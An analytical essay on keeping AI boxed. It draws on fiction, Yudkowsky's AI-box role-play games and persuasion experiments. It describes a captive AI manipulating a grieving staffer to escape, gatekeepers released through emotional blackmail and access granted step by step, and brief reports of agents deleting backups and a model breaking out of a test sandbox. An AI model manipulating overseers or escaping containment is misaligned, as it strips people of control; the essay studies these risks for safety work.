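The park's staff in the novel are also careless in a believable way. They built the software to check for missing animals and never thought about extra ones, so it stops counting once it reaches the expected number. Nobody notices that there are too many animals and that they must be breeding, and some have left the island before Nedry sabotages the park's systems.

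The analogy with AI is weakest at the theft itself. Nedry steals embryos, and the full-grown dinosaurs escape because of how he does it. A researcher who stole a confined AI model would release it by stealing it. The dinosaurs also can't offer Nedry more money than the rival company, as a capable AI conceivably could.

Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, take a different lesson from Crichton. They recall Ian Malcolm, the mathematician who complains that the park's scientists never asked whether they should do what they could. His complaint is a warning about hubris, which better vetting of programmers wouldn't prevent.

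### Wishes that come out wrong

Most genie stories are about a different danger, that a wish will be granted too literally. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, used several such stories in a lecture in December 1959. The published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), describes the magic in them as "literal-minded". In one, a sorcerer's apprentice orders a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. In another, W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son.

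Wiener used the tales to make an argument about timing. People control what they do by watching the results and making corrections. If a machine acts faster than they can follow, they may not learn that something is wrong until too late, even if they have a working off switch. He imagined a bottle factory run by a program that maximises output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who can't intervene in time had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

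Wiener's list also includes the fisherman's jinni, which doesn't belong there. Wiener tells the story only as far as the jinni's vow to kill, and the fisherman hasn't wished for anything by that point. His problem is a hostile captive, and wording a wish more carefully would not have helped him.

Wiener came closer to the problem of unreliable keepers when he wrote about slavery. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and Wiener thought that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have directed the actions of their duller Roman owners. He gave no example, so this is a guess about history, but it describes a captive who gains control without escaping, through an owner who thinks he is giving the orders. Decades later, a post on the LessWrong forum, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical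 Consequences of Automation"*, noted that parts of the lecture overlap strongly with current discussions of AI risk.

Raghavan and Schneier wrote their essay 66 years after Wiener's and could draw on examples from real AI agents. One agent deleted a company's database and all its backups after running into a problem during a routine task. Another got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. In July 2026, an OpenAI model left the isolated environment of a hacking test and broke into another company. Raghavan and Schneier compare each case to King Midas, who asked for a golden touch and could not list in advance everything he didn't want turned to gold. They propose measuring the problem with a "genie coefficient", which is how far an agent's actions drift from what the person meant.

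This measure is useful, but it doesn't show whether the keepers can be trusted. If engineers brought the coefficient down to zero, a laboratory director who wanted to ruin a competitor and asked the AI to do it would get exactly that. A genie that understood Midas would have made him safer, but not necessarily his neighbours. Raghavan and Schneier write that AI changes how quickly someone grants the wish and "how few people have to agree" first. A king once needed officials and soldiers to carry out his orders, and some of them could refuse.

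### *Life 3.0*, step by step

Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, opened his 2017 book *Life 3.0* with a story about keepers who have good wording and good security, and who plan to rule the world. Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man* (2017) reprints that opening. The story follows the Omega Team, a secretive group inside a technology company, whose members the chief executive picked for their talent, ambition and idealism. They have built an AI called Prometheus, and they believe that if they don't act first, someone less idealistic will.

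They launch at nine on a Friday morning, after telling their families they are on a company retreat. Prometheus is good at programming AI systems, so it starts by redesigning itself, and by two in the afternoon its fifth version has far exceeded the team's benchmarks. That night they put it to work on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Every dollar they spend on computing brings in more than two. Their money doubles every eight hours until they are making about a million dollars a day, and making more than that would attract attention.

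The Omegas keep Prometheus in a guarded room with no internet connection, and it can send messages and documents only to a computer that they control. Software that it writes for outside use runs inside a simulated computer called Pandora's Box. For a transcription job, one audio file goes in and one text file comes out, and then the system wipes the program's memory and reinstalls it. The Omegas had hoped to earn $10 billion by selling computer games, but they give up the plan because games cannot run in such a box.

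The Omegas sell animated series instead, and after three months their media company takes in more than $100 million a day. They pass research reports written by Prometheus to hired engineers, who think colleagues at other sites wrote them. Companies around the world, all secretly owned by the Omegas, start selling remarkable batteries, solar panels and drugs. Within a year of first running Prometheus, the Omegas also set up free news channels to win viewers' trust. About two years in, they start using that trust to promote tax cuts, smaller armies, open borders and other policies that weaken governments. Prometheus picks the candidates who win the elections. An alliance of the Omegas' companies gradually takes over the work of states, until a single power runs the planet.

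Prometheus works as the "perfect oracle", and its keepers carry its answers into the world. It never tricks anyone into letting it out. Tegmark argues for some steps in the story and only narrates others.

| Step in the story | Support it receives |
|---|---|
| Prometheus rapidly improves itself | Argued, from the mathematician Irving Good's reasoning in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design better ones still. The one-day timetable is only narrated. |
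| It earns money unnoticed | Argued, with costs, returns and a reason for choosing tasks where good work looks human |
| The box holds | Partly argued, through a detailed design that Tegmark later criticises |
| No Omega talks, steals a copy or turns against the others | Narrated |
| Outsiders fail to trace the companies to one owner | Narrated, with credit to lawyers, cover stories and disinformation |
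| Voters accept the new order | Partly argued. The poorest half of humanity had about 4% of world income, so the companies could win them over cheaply. |
| The remaining dictators fall | Narrated in one sentence |

The steps that depend on the keepers have the least support. Tegmark never gives the size of the team, but suppose it has fifty members and each has a 1% chance per year of revealing the secret. The chance that all of them stay silent for five years is 0.99 to the power of 250, or about 8%. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, and a team of ten would have about a 60% chance. But the plot works only if the plotters are much more reliable than keepers are in most stories, and the only reason Tegmark gives for their reliability is the chief executive's good judgement of character.

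Their idealism is no reassurance to anyone else either. Every rival team could tell itself that somebody worse would otherwise get there first.

The box also becomes looser over the course of the story. Prometheus begins with a stored copy of much of the web and no internet connection, but by the time the Omegas run news channels, it is finding stories by monitoring the internet in real time. No scene shows anyone discussing or approving this change. Tegmark may just have lost track of a detail, but a real laboratory could also relax its restrictions gradually, with each change looking like part of the job.

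Later in *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) returns to the story and considers it highly likely that Prometheus would escape. He first argues that it would have a reason to try, even if its only goal were to help humanity flourish. In his analogy, a disease has killed everyone over the age of five except you, and some kindergartners have locked you in a cell and told you to help them. They won't let you out to show them how to plant food, and you must teach them to read before you can write them instructions. Tegmark reasons that you would try to get out *because* you wanted to help them.

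He then narrates how it might happen. Steve, a junior Omega, recently lost his wife in a traffic accident. One night Prometheus shows him a simulation of her on the terminal, built from her videos and writing, and she begs him to confirm that it is really him. The rules forbid this, but Prometheus has never before asked for anything improper and the team has become less strict. Steve types "yes". He then turns on a camera, and the next night he brings in her old laptop and takes it home again. Each step seems fairly harmless to him, but together they are enough for Prometheus to get out.

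The scene combines carelessness and persuasion, since the story works only if Steve is alone at the terminal and his colleagues have relaxed. Tegmark suggests having at least two people present, recording everything and allowing only typed text. Even then, he writes, Prometheus could offer people so much of what they craved that "group defection could be possible". He claims only that this is possible, and gives no evidence of how likely a whole group would be to give way.

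The keepers might also lose Prometheus to other people. Tegmark imagines armed agents arresting the Omegas and seizing their technology. The agents might work for a government, or they might be a foreign power's men disguised as federal agents. Somebody else may then end up deciding how to use the AI, however noble the chief executive's aims.

In *Prometheus Wired*, a critical review of the book, Impett calls the opening an "Asimov-esque tale" and notes that Tegmark thinks Prometheus would escape sooner or later. The two parts of the book are more useful together than either is alone, because in the opening the box holds and its owners take over the world, while in the later chapter the box fails and Prometheus is free to take over instead.

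### A power that nobody should hold

The Omegas never seriously consider giving Prometheus up, but characters in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* have to consider giving up the One Ring, which gives its bearer power over others and corrupts those who keep it. Frodo, a hobbit, offers it to the wizard Gandalf, who refuses because he would be tempted to use it out of pity and a wish to do good. Boromir, a soldier whose city is under attack, wants to use it against the enemy and tries to take it by force. Frodo carries it to the volcano where he can destroy it, but then claims it for himself. The Ring is destroyed only because Gollum, a former owner, bites it from Frodo's hand and falls into the fire.

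As an image for AI, the Ring supports a stronger claim than the other stories do. They leave open the hope of finding a better keeper, but in Tolkien even the best candidates would fail. The one apparent exception is Tom Bombadil, a cheerful woodland being who puts the Ring on and is unaffected. When someone proposes giving it to him, Gandalf objects that he would soon forget about it or throw it away. Bombadil is incorruptible but very careless, and a laboratory that screens its staff for greed might not notice such carelessness.

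Tolkien's Ring corrupts people by magic, though, so the novel takes for granted that no group can be trusted with such power, which a real argument would have to establish. There is also only one Ring, and destroying it ends the threat, but destroying one AI model would not stop a rival from training another. Refusing to use AI would also give up more. The Ring is mainly good for domination, while a capable AI could also cure diseases, and people who need those cures could fairly object to a refusal like Gandalf's.

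### The case against arguing from stories

A year before his story about the aliens, Yudkowsky published the best-known objection to this way of arguing, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He had used the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to Nesov, Ravid and steven0461 in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*. He complained that people treat films as if they were reports from another planet. One person mentions building a very smart AI, and another asks whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. The second person doesn't believe the film, but uses it like a case from history.

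Part of his objection is about detail. A forecaster can say "I don't know" or spread the probability over several outcomes, while a novelist has to choose one. A plot with twenty yes-or-no details has about a million possible versions, and the author has picked one because it makes a good story. Singling out that version takes twenty bits of evidence, each of which halves the possibilities. Yudkowsky argues that people who begin a debate with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" skip most of this work and test a very specific idea without asking why it deserved their attention.

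Writers also favor plots that are entertaining over plots that are likely. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in 2002 when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning. That may be much more likely than a war in which human heroes beat an army of robots, but it would be less fun to watch. Bostrom calls this distortion "good-story bias".

This bias is severe in stories about keepers. If Caleb had reported Ava's first suspicious remark and flown home, there would be no film. Fictional gatekeepers would fail at about the same rate whether real ones were hopeless or excellent, so their failures are almost no evidence about real gatekeepers. The bias probably also affects which failures people imagine. A lonely man talking to a captive through glass makes a better scene than a committee that relaxes its network rules a little every few months,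 even though the committee might be the bigger danger.

Films may also misdirect attention. Parra-Orlandoni (2026), in *AI Shadow Prince*, argues that decades of films have taught people to watch for the day a machine "wakes up", and so to think about what AI is instead of what it does. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) treats tales of AI that wants to survive or manipulates people as more revealing about the tellers than about language models. Social scientists have found that such stories encourage audiences to see AI negatively. That could make people more willing to confine an AI without necessarily making them more suspicious of the people who control it. Yet an organization's director might carry out a private scheme using an AI that has no will of its own.

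None of this makes the dangers in the stories improbable. Suppose Steve's escape scene requires five independent circumstances, from his bereavement to the old laptop, and each has an even chance. The scene then has about a 3% chance of happening. But if there were twenty independent routes out, each just as unlikely, the chance that at least one would work is about 47%. A reader who dismisses the scene as far-fetched has judged only one route. Nobody knows how many routes there are or how likely each is, and more stories wouldn't establish either.

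### What a story can add

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote on the same forum, defended a more limited use of fiction. Dai (2010), in *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight*, agreed that a story can't provide much evidence but argued that it can provide insight. One main form of insight is a hypothesis that a person had never considered and that deserves more than a negligible probability. This is useful because people, unlike a perfect reasoner, can't consider every hypothesis and can go wrong by overlooking one.

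Such an omission is hard for the people who made it to correct. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by how well it predicted the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. Staff at a laboratory that has listed only the ways its AI could escape may notice their director growing unusually rich and not see it as relevant to safety. A story can add "the owner misuses it" to the list, but the probability of that hypothesis has to come from another source, such as the record of what people in similar positions have done.

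One reader answered Dai that these hypotheses ought to come from serious analysis, since storytellers look for settings that entertain. Another agreed that this would be ideal but thought most people would never have come across certain ideas about the future if they had had to wait for the studies. *Learning from counterfactuals*, a 2020 forum post, adds another defence, that living through an imagined catastrophe in a story can teach readers about their own reactions. A technician who has winced at Steve typing "yes" might hesitate before making a similar exception.

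*Life 3.0* passes Dai's test better than most of the other stories because it raises the possibility that a box might work perfectly and leave everyone else at the mercy of its owners. This was much easier to miss than the possibility that an AI might talk its way out, which nobody in the containment debate needed a film to suggest by 2017. Billy Brown had missed it in 1998 when he answered Brian Atkins's corporate scenario.

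## Role-played tests of a human gatekeeper

*AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) presents the long-running argument over whether an AI could talk its way out of a box as a dialogue. One person suggests keeping an AI in sealed hardware with a single channel to its programmers. The other replies that an AI much cleverer than a human would make its keepers want to let it out. The first sees "no chance" of that, since a gatekeeper can always say no. The second then proposes a test in which they meet in a private chat, one playing the AI and the other the gatekeeper. If the AI is still in the box at the end, the gatekeeper gets ten dollars.

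Yudkowsky had by then played the AI twice and been let out both times. Engineers have since cited the result in work on containment. Babcock and colleagues report that he succeeded even though the gatekeepers had a monetary incentive, and that others replicated the result. Both statements are true, but the incentive was small and the replications are mixed.

### The rules

The first two games had only two agreed rules, secrecy and a minimum length of two hours. Yudkowsky wrote the full protocol after the second game, and reports that he had voluntarily followed its rules for the AI player in both games.

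The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and willingly decides to let the AI out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words doesn't count. Otherwise the AI player may lie, plead or manipulate without any ethical limit, but may not use real-world inducements, such as offering a hundred dollars or hiring someone to make threats. The AI can still promise the gatekeeper anything within the role-play. The only real money at stake is the sum the AI player forfeits if the gatekeeper doesn't let the AI out.

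The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed minimum time, but can resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character. After that, the gatekeeper can win by leaving, so the game continues only as long as the AI player can persuade the gatekeeper to stay.

The AI player also controls much of the fictional world. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can supply one, and both players treat it as real. If the gatekeeper inspects the AI's source code, the AI player decides what the inspection finds, because an advanced enough AI might disguise its code. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player announces that a week has passed.

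One gatekeeper has the sole power, and the recognised right, to decide whether to let the AI out. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree.

Yudkowsky would play only against people who proposed boxing as a safeguard and could not imagine how even a superhuman AI would persuade them to let it out. He was testing their confidence and did not try to make the contest fair. It would be a legitimate result if one side had no chance of winning.

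### Yudkowsky's five games

Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and let the AI out. David McFadzean played in July for $20. He knew Russell had lost and reasonably replied that this proved nothing about him, but he let the AI out too. McFadzean could have logged off after two hours without letting the AI out, but the game took about four, as Yudkowsky told Hal Finney, another member of the mailing list.

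Yudkowsky recounts in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that people then began offering much larger sums, in one case $5,000, which the gatekeeper would now pay if the AI got out. He checked that these opponents could afford to lose and played three more games. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped, writing, "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose."

Yudkowsky thus won both games played for small stakes and one of the three played for large ones. Real money may make gatekeepers more resolute, but five games are too few to establish this. If the stakes made no difference and three of the five games were going to end in release anyway, the chance that both small-stakes games would be among those three is 3/10. The opponents had also changed. Yudkowsky thought the later ones were mostly curious and did not sincerely believe that a superhuman AI would fail to persuade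 them. The gatekeeper who lost a large-stakes game later recalled trying to be indifferent to the money and wanting to see the methods.

### What happened when other people played

Justin Corwin played the largest series, with 26 games. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, he had no time limit and approached his subjects himself, whereas Yudkowsky's subjects had come to him. The page reports that both men got out in many games but not all, and gives no count for Corwin. A forum commenter with an "extremely fallible memory" recalled what may be the same series. In that account, everybody released the AI except one religious woman, who thought artificial intelligence was immoral and would not discuss it past a certain point.

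A player known as Tuxedage left a fuller record in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, which describes two games from 2013. Tuxedage won one as the AI, and won the other as the gatekeeper by talking the AI player into conceding.

Tuxedage won as the AI against SoundLogic, a gatekeeper who had never lost and who put Tuxedage's chances at 1%, or 10% after hearing about earlier games. Tuxedage had researched SoundLogic's opinions and written a script of 30 to 40 possible approaches, from logical argument to emotional blackmail, but had time for seven or eight at most. SoundLogic gave in and lost $40. A third player read the logs and confirmed that both had kept to the rules.

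Two more gatekeepers then paid $300 each to play, with another $750 due if they let the AI out. Tuxedage estimated a 90% chance of winning the first game and 85% for the second, and lost both. If those estimates had been right, the chance of losing both would have been 1.5%. But the players changed the rules of the first game after Tuxedage made the estimate, letting the gatekeeper decide what was true in the fictional world. Tuxedage later won another game, making two wins in five games as the AI.

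The two gatekeepers who won were less confident afterward than before. Both said they had come close to giving in, and they put Tuxedage's chances against an average person at 80% and 90%. Those figures are hard to reconcile with Tuxedage's record. Tuxedage wondered whether the wins had come from luck, and whether people who had paid $300 for an experience were inclined to think it had been impressive.

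Almost all these conversations are secret. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) is an exception. It publishes the logs of one game, except for a part that the players lost and rebuilt from memory. The gatekeeper had put the chance of release at 0%. He spent most of the session asking questions to use up the time, and the AI appealed mainly to his compassion. The two had agreed that the AI would lose if it was still inside after two and a half hours, but the gatekeeper forgot to check the time and released it after two hours and 32 minutes.

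A neutral reader reviewed that game and accepted it as a win, with one reservation. The players had agreed beforehand that competent people had built the AI, which may have made the gatekeeper more trusting. They were also old role-playing partners, and pinkgothic felt the win was due more to chance than skill.

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a first-hand account by a software engineer who posts as datawitch. Datawitch at first dismissed the challenge because losing seemed impossible, but let the AI out after about four hours. The opponent was a housemate typing from another room. No money was at stake, and they did not announce the game publicly in advance, though datawitch had told a few friends.

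Other AI players failed to persuade their gatekeepers. In *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*, a player called Double describes bluffing that the conversation would become extremely unpleasant unless the gatekeeper ended it. The gatekeeper replied "Acknowledged" and carried on, and Double eventually forfeited. Double admits that the plan exploited the rule against walking away and is of little use to AI researchers.

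*I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucracy. When the AI player made a suggestion, the gatekeeper replied that the law forbade testing it, or left to consult a colleague and came back with a question. Everything took three times as long as the AI player expected, and after two hours and twenty minutes the gatekeeper had not released the AI.

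By then, however, the gatekeeper had given the AI the medical databases of 500 hospitals, constant video from people's mobile phones, and permission to release microscopic robots of its own design into the atmosphere. Under Yudkowsky's rules this was a win for the gatekeeper, since nobody had decided to let the AI go, but in any ordinary sense the gatekeeper had released it in a series of separately approved steps.

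| AI player | Games | AI let out | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | 2 | Stakes of $10 and $20 |
| Yudkowsky, later | 3 | 1 | Stakes in the thousands of dollars |
| Corwin | 26 | "Many", with no count given | No time limit, subjects he approached |
| Tuxedage | 5 | 2 | Paid games, some with logs checked by another player |
| Tuxedage's opponent, 2013 | 1 | 0 | AI player conceded |
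| pinkgothic | 1 | 1 | Most of the log published |
| datawitch's housemate | 1 | 1 | No money at stake |
| Double | 1 | 0 | Witnessed, AI player forfeited |
| Player facing the "bureaucracy" | 1 | 0 | Wide access granted in steps |

Leaving out Corwin's series, the AI got out in seven of these fifteen games.

### What one release can refute

If Russell was playing in earnest, his decision to let Yudkowsky out was enough to refute the claim that no gatekeeper could ever be persuaded. An AI that was much better at persuasion than Yudkowsky, and had more time, could presumably have persuaded Russell too.

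A gatekeeper's win doesn't support a comparable conclusion. Double's bluff failed because it was a poor one, which tells us very little about what a superintelligence would have tried. The game can therefore expose overconfidence in a gatekeeper, but it can't show that a gatekeeper is safe.

Russell's decision to let the AI out showed only that he had been wrong about himself. McFadzean was entitled to think he was different, but it should have worried him that Russell had felt just as sure. One of the gatekeepers who beat Tuxedage had assumed he couldn't lose because he couldn't imagine an argument that would move him. He came to see this as a terrible way to estimate how persuadable he was. Being unable to think of such an argument tells people less about their resistance than about their imagination.

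All of this depends on whether the gatekeepers meant what they said. In July 2002 Finney asked why the gatekeepers had wanted to keep the AI in the box, and what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He suggested that other people question gatekeepers in public beforehand and give them reasons to hold firm, so that a later release would be more impressive. Yudkowsky called this "a very interesting point" and added it to the rules page as a recommendation.

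### Why the games give no failure rate

The games don't establish how often gatekeepers fail, so they can't be used to quantify the limit that gatekeepers place on a box's reliability. Even if Yudkowsky's five opponents had been a random sample, three releases in five games would give the usual 95% confidence interval for the true release rate a range of about 15% to about 95%.

The gatekeepers were far from a random sample. Yudkowsky's first two opponents had said they could not be persuaded, and most later players came from a forum whose members enjoy taking strange arguments seriously. One commenter suspected that this made them unusually easy to persuade. People who volunteer for such a contest may also be more stubborn than average, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

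The published games are a biased selection as well. The AI was released in seven of the fifteen, nearly half, but Tuxedage wrote in 2013 that wins for the AI were "definitely the exception", out of a great many games. One reader of datawitch's account had won easily as a gatekeeper and never written it up, and wondered how many others had done the same. Suppose that people play a hundred games and the AI gets out in five. If all five of those gatekeepers publish their stories, but only five of the other ninety-five do, the published release rate will be 50%.

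The tests also had no control group, so nobody can tell how many releases the AI player's persuasion caused. In a control group, gatekeepers would spend two hours with an AI player who chats pleasantly and never argues for freedom. Some of them might open the box anyway, out of boredom or curiosity, or because they want the public to worry more about AI.

Secrecy makes these problems harder to solve. In July 2002 Yudkowsky explained that people who read a transcript would say it wouldn't have convinced them, and would go on believing themselves safe. This is a fair worry, since a gatekeeper who can resist one approach might fall for another. But when pinkgothic published a log, the response only partly matched his prediction. One reader did say, almost word for word, that he or she would never have done what the gatekeeper did, but also called the log very convincing evidence of what would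 happen with a real boxed AI. Another still found the result hard to believe but accepted that it seemed real, after not accepting this about the secret games.

Outsiders can't check the secret games for bribes, faked results or a gatekeeper who gave in to help a cause. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a forum thread that Byzantine Laser started, one participant pointed out that the two players could even be the same person. Another, who knew some of those involved, vouched for their sincerity but wanted someone to run the experiment properly and publish it. Yudkowsky has written that he offered no bribe, had no clever trick and "just did it the hard way".

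A better reason for some privacy is that players say things they would never say in public. datawitch thought that expecting an audience would have changed the conversation. A trusted third person could read the log and answer a few set questions, such as whether any real-world reward changed hands. That would meet most of the objections without publishing anything intimate, and Tuxedage's games came close to it. Secrecy also has a practical drawback, because a laboratory would want its gatekeepers to study past failures. One gatekeeper who beat Tuxedage thought there was a large chance he would have lost if he had not read Tuxedage's earlier posts.

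Releasing the AI in these tests does no harm, which is the most obvious difference from a real box. Russell gave up only $10, whereas a real gatekeeper might fear for his job or for everyone's life. Some forum members are so sure this difference matters that they have offered to act as gatekeepers, staking $10,000 against an AI player's $1,000. At those odds, any AI player with better than a one-in-eleven chance of getting out should accept, so a run of such games would be a much stronger test than any so far.

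But the missing stakes affect both sides. The cancer cure in the game is fictional, so the gatekeeper never has to refuse a real one while patients wait. Adding money doesn't fix this, because it gives the player a reason to say no even when the character would have said yes. The shift is also short. datawitch was worn out after four hours and imagined doing the same thing for eight hours every day.

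Using a human to play the AI probably understates the danger in some ways. Human players get tired and have scruples, and Tuxedage held back the approach that seemed most likely to work, partly because it was so unpleasant. It is also harder now to assume that a human player is more persuasive than an AI would be, since *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found AI more persuasive in other kinds of conversation. But a human player can simply declare that the AI's cure works or that its code has passed inspection, which a real AI couldn't do. When Tuxedage gave up that advantage, the gatekeeper won, though we can't tell from one game whether that was the reason.

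Language models have taken part in similar exercises, but mostly against each other. The blog post *AI-Box adversarial training* describes having two copies of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, argue as gatekeeper and captive. The research paper *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) includes a wargame in which a fictional company relies on watchdog systems to keep its main AI contained. Such exercises are easy to repeat, so they could provide the large number of trials that the human games lack. However, they would measure a machine's resistance, so a laboratory would still have to test people to learn about its staff.

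Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" on the page of rules and leaves readers to decide whether anecdotes are better than nothing. He never claimed to have measured how often gatekeepers let the AI out.

### The parts of the job that the rules leave out

The game gives its gatekeeper more power than a sensible laboratory would. Yudkowsky knew this and listed variations for other people to try. In one, the AI has to persuade all or a majority of a committee. In another, the gatekeeper can physically open the box but has no right to, such as a technician with a key. In a more elaborate version, several gatekeepers can each open the box but may do so only if they all agree. The AI can talk secretly to any of them, and each can report the conversation to the others, truthfully or not.

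These versions are closer to how institutions guard things. Sceptics of the game often bring up prisons. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* observes that guards rarely let anyone go because of something a prisoner said. Byzantine Laser expected the AI to win much less often against three gatekeepers than against one. The standard game can't test that guess, because its rules bar the gatekeeper from consulting real friends or making the AI address an imaginary committee.

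The gatekeeper also cannot take time away to reconsider, which may matter a great deal. When asked afterwards whether the release had been right, SoundLogic decided after some reflection that it had not, and described having been in a "let the AI out" phase. A mandatory one-week wait might have prevented the release, but in the game the AI player can skip the week. pinkgothic thought the defeated gatekeeper would do very well in real life, with time to step away and talk to other people.

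Even a fixed closing time would have helped the gatekeepers. McFadzean, datawitch and the gatekeeper who played against pinkgothic all gave in after they could have stopped and won. One of Tuxedage's opponents had to leave after two and a half hours. Tuxedage partly blamed the loss on that and resolved to choose gatekeepers with at least four hours free. In a laboratory, someone other than the gatekeeper could end the session.

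Other omissions make the game too easy for gatekeepers. The AI can't win by hiding something dangerous in something useful it gives the gatekeeper, which is how Vinge's prisoner got free and how the bureaucratic gatekeeper would have lost. Yudkowsky suggested a version in which a judge reads the chat and decides whether the AI has done this. The rules also leave out the janitor with a mobile phone and anyone else who might open the box by mistake.

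None of the suggested versions covers a gatekeeper with bad intentions. A player could accept the cancer cure, sell it, ask for a plan to take over a rival company, and still win the game by refusing every plea for release until the two hours ran out.

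## Experiments on how people respond to persuasive machines

Unlike the AI-box games, experiments on AI persuasion have control groups. Researchers randomly assign people to talk with a persuasive machine or do something else, then compare the results. The experiments concern political opinions, quiz answers and small donations. Psychologists and medical researchers have also tested whether people are reluctant to switch a machine off and whether they accept its output without checking, which are two other ways an overseer might fail.

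### How far one conversation moves an opinion

The largest trial comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and several universities. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults chat with language models about 707 political issues. Each model had instructions to argue for a particular position, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. On a scale from 0 to 100, the conversations moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the model's position, compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had started out disagreeing. A month after one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

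The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The most persuasive set-ups made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of those claims were inaccurate. The average set-up made fewer than six, and 16% of them were inaccurate.

Giving the model personal details about its listener added less than half a point. This conflicts with *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024, final version 2025), a smaller debate experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would come to agree with it more were 81.7% higher than with a human debater, which would turn an even chance into about 65%. Without the information, GPT-4 had no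 statistically significant advantage. The margin of error on the personalised result ran from 26% to 161%, so the larger trial is the better guide. Neither experiment tested a model that had learned about a gatekeeper over months of conversation.

Earlier comparisons between AI and human persuaders gave mixed results, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributed much of the variation to context. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against much stronger human persuaders. They ran nearly 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people, some of whom talked to a chatbot about a neutral topic as a control. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, had eight paid hours to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's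 views by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the same AI, but it still outperformed them by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to about 55 words every minute and a half. It normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words. This is the closest thing to an experimental test of the narrow channels that containment researchers recommend. The restriction reduced the persuasive effect by about 30%, to nearly ten points. Participants also rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower for how much they had learned from it, so the narrower channel reduced the benefit to them too.

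### From opinions to actions

A gatekeeper may come to think that release would be reasonable without acting on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured actions as well as opinions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. After talking to an AI for about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition with their name and email address. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral conversation.

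The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither differed reliably from zero. Opinions shifted mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

This matters for choosing gatekeepers because the person most at risk may be someone who already thinks the restrictions have gone on too long and needs little persuading, rather than a firm believer in confinement. A laboratory that tested only how well its staff defended the case for confinement could miss such a person.

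Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found a similar effect on donations of real money. They let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new bonus and detected no effect from either the canvassers or the AI.

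These experiments show that AI can change what people do as well as what they say. They don't show that it can make someone break a rule, because the participants were asked for small things, a signature and a pound, that they hadn't promised to withhold.

### Advice from a machine with a good record

The main experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) had 1,242 participants. Some earned money for correct answers in a ten-question quiz, and others earned it by steering quiz-takers towards answers that the researchers had chosen. The AI persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the assigned answer was wrong, quiz-takers chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% of the time with a human persuader. People who took the quiz alone were wrong about 30% of the time, so Claude's deception lowered accuracy by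 roughly 15 percentage points.

Claude's influence fell by about one point per question. The drop was clearest after a quiz-taker had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Quiz-takers went along with Claude 72.6% of the time before such an experience and 60.5% of the time afterwards. Human persuaders lost no influence in the same situation.

People can learn to distrust a machine that misleads them, but only if they notice that it has. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five reasoning questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. When participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, they followed an accurate AI 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the AI that was always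 wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time, and the accurate one 38%.

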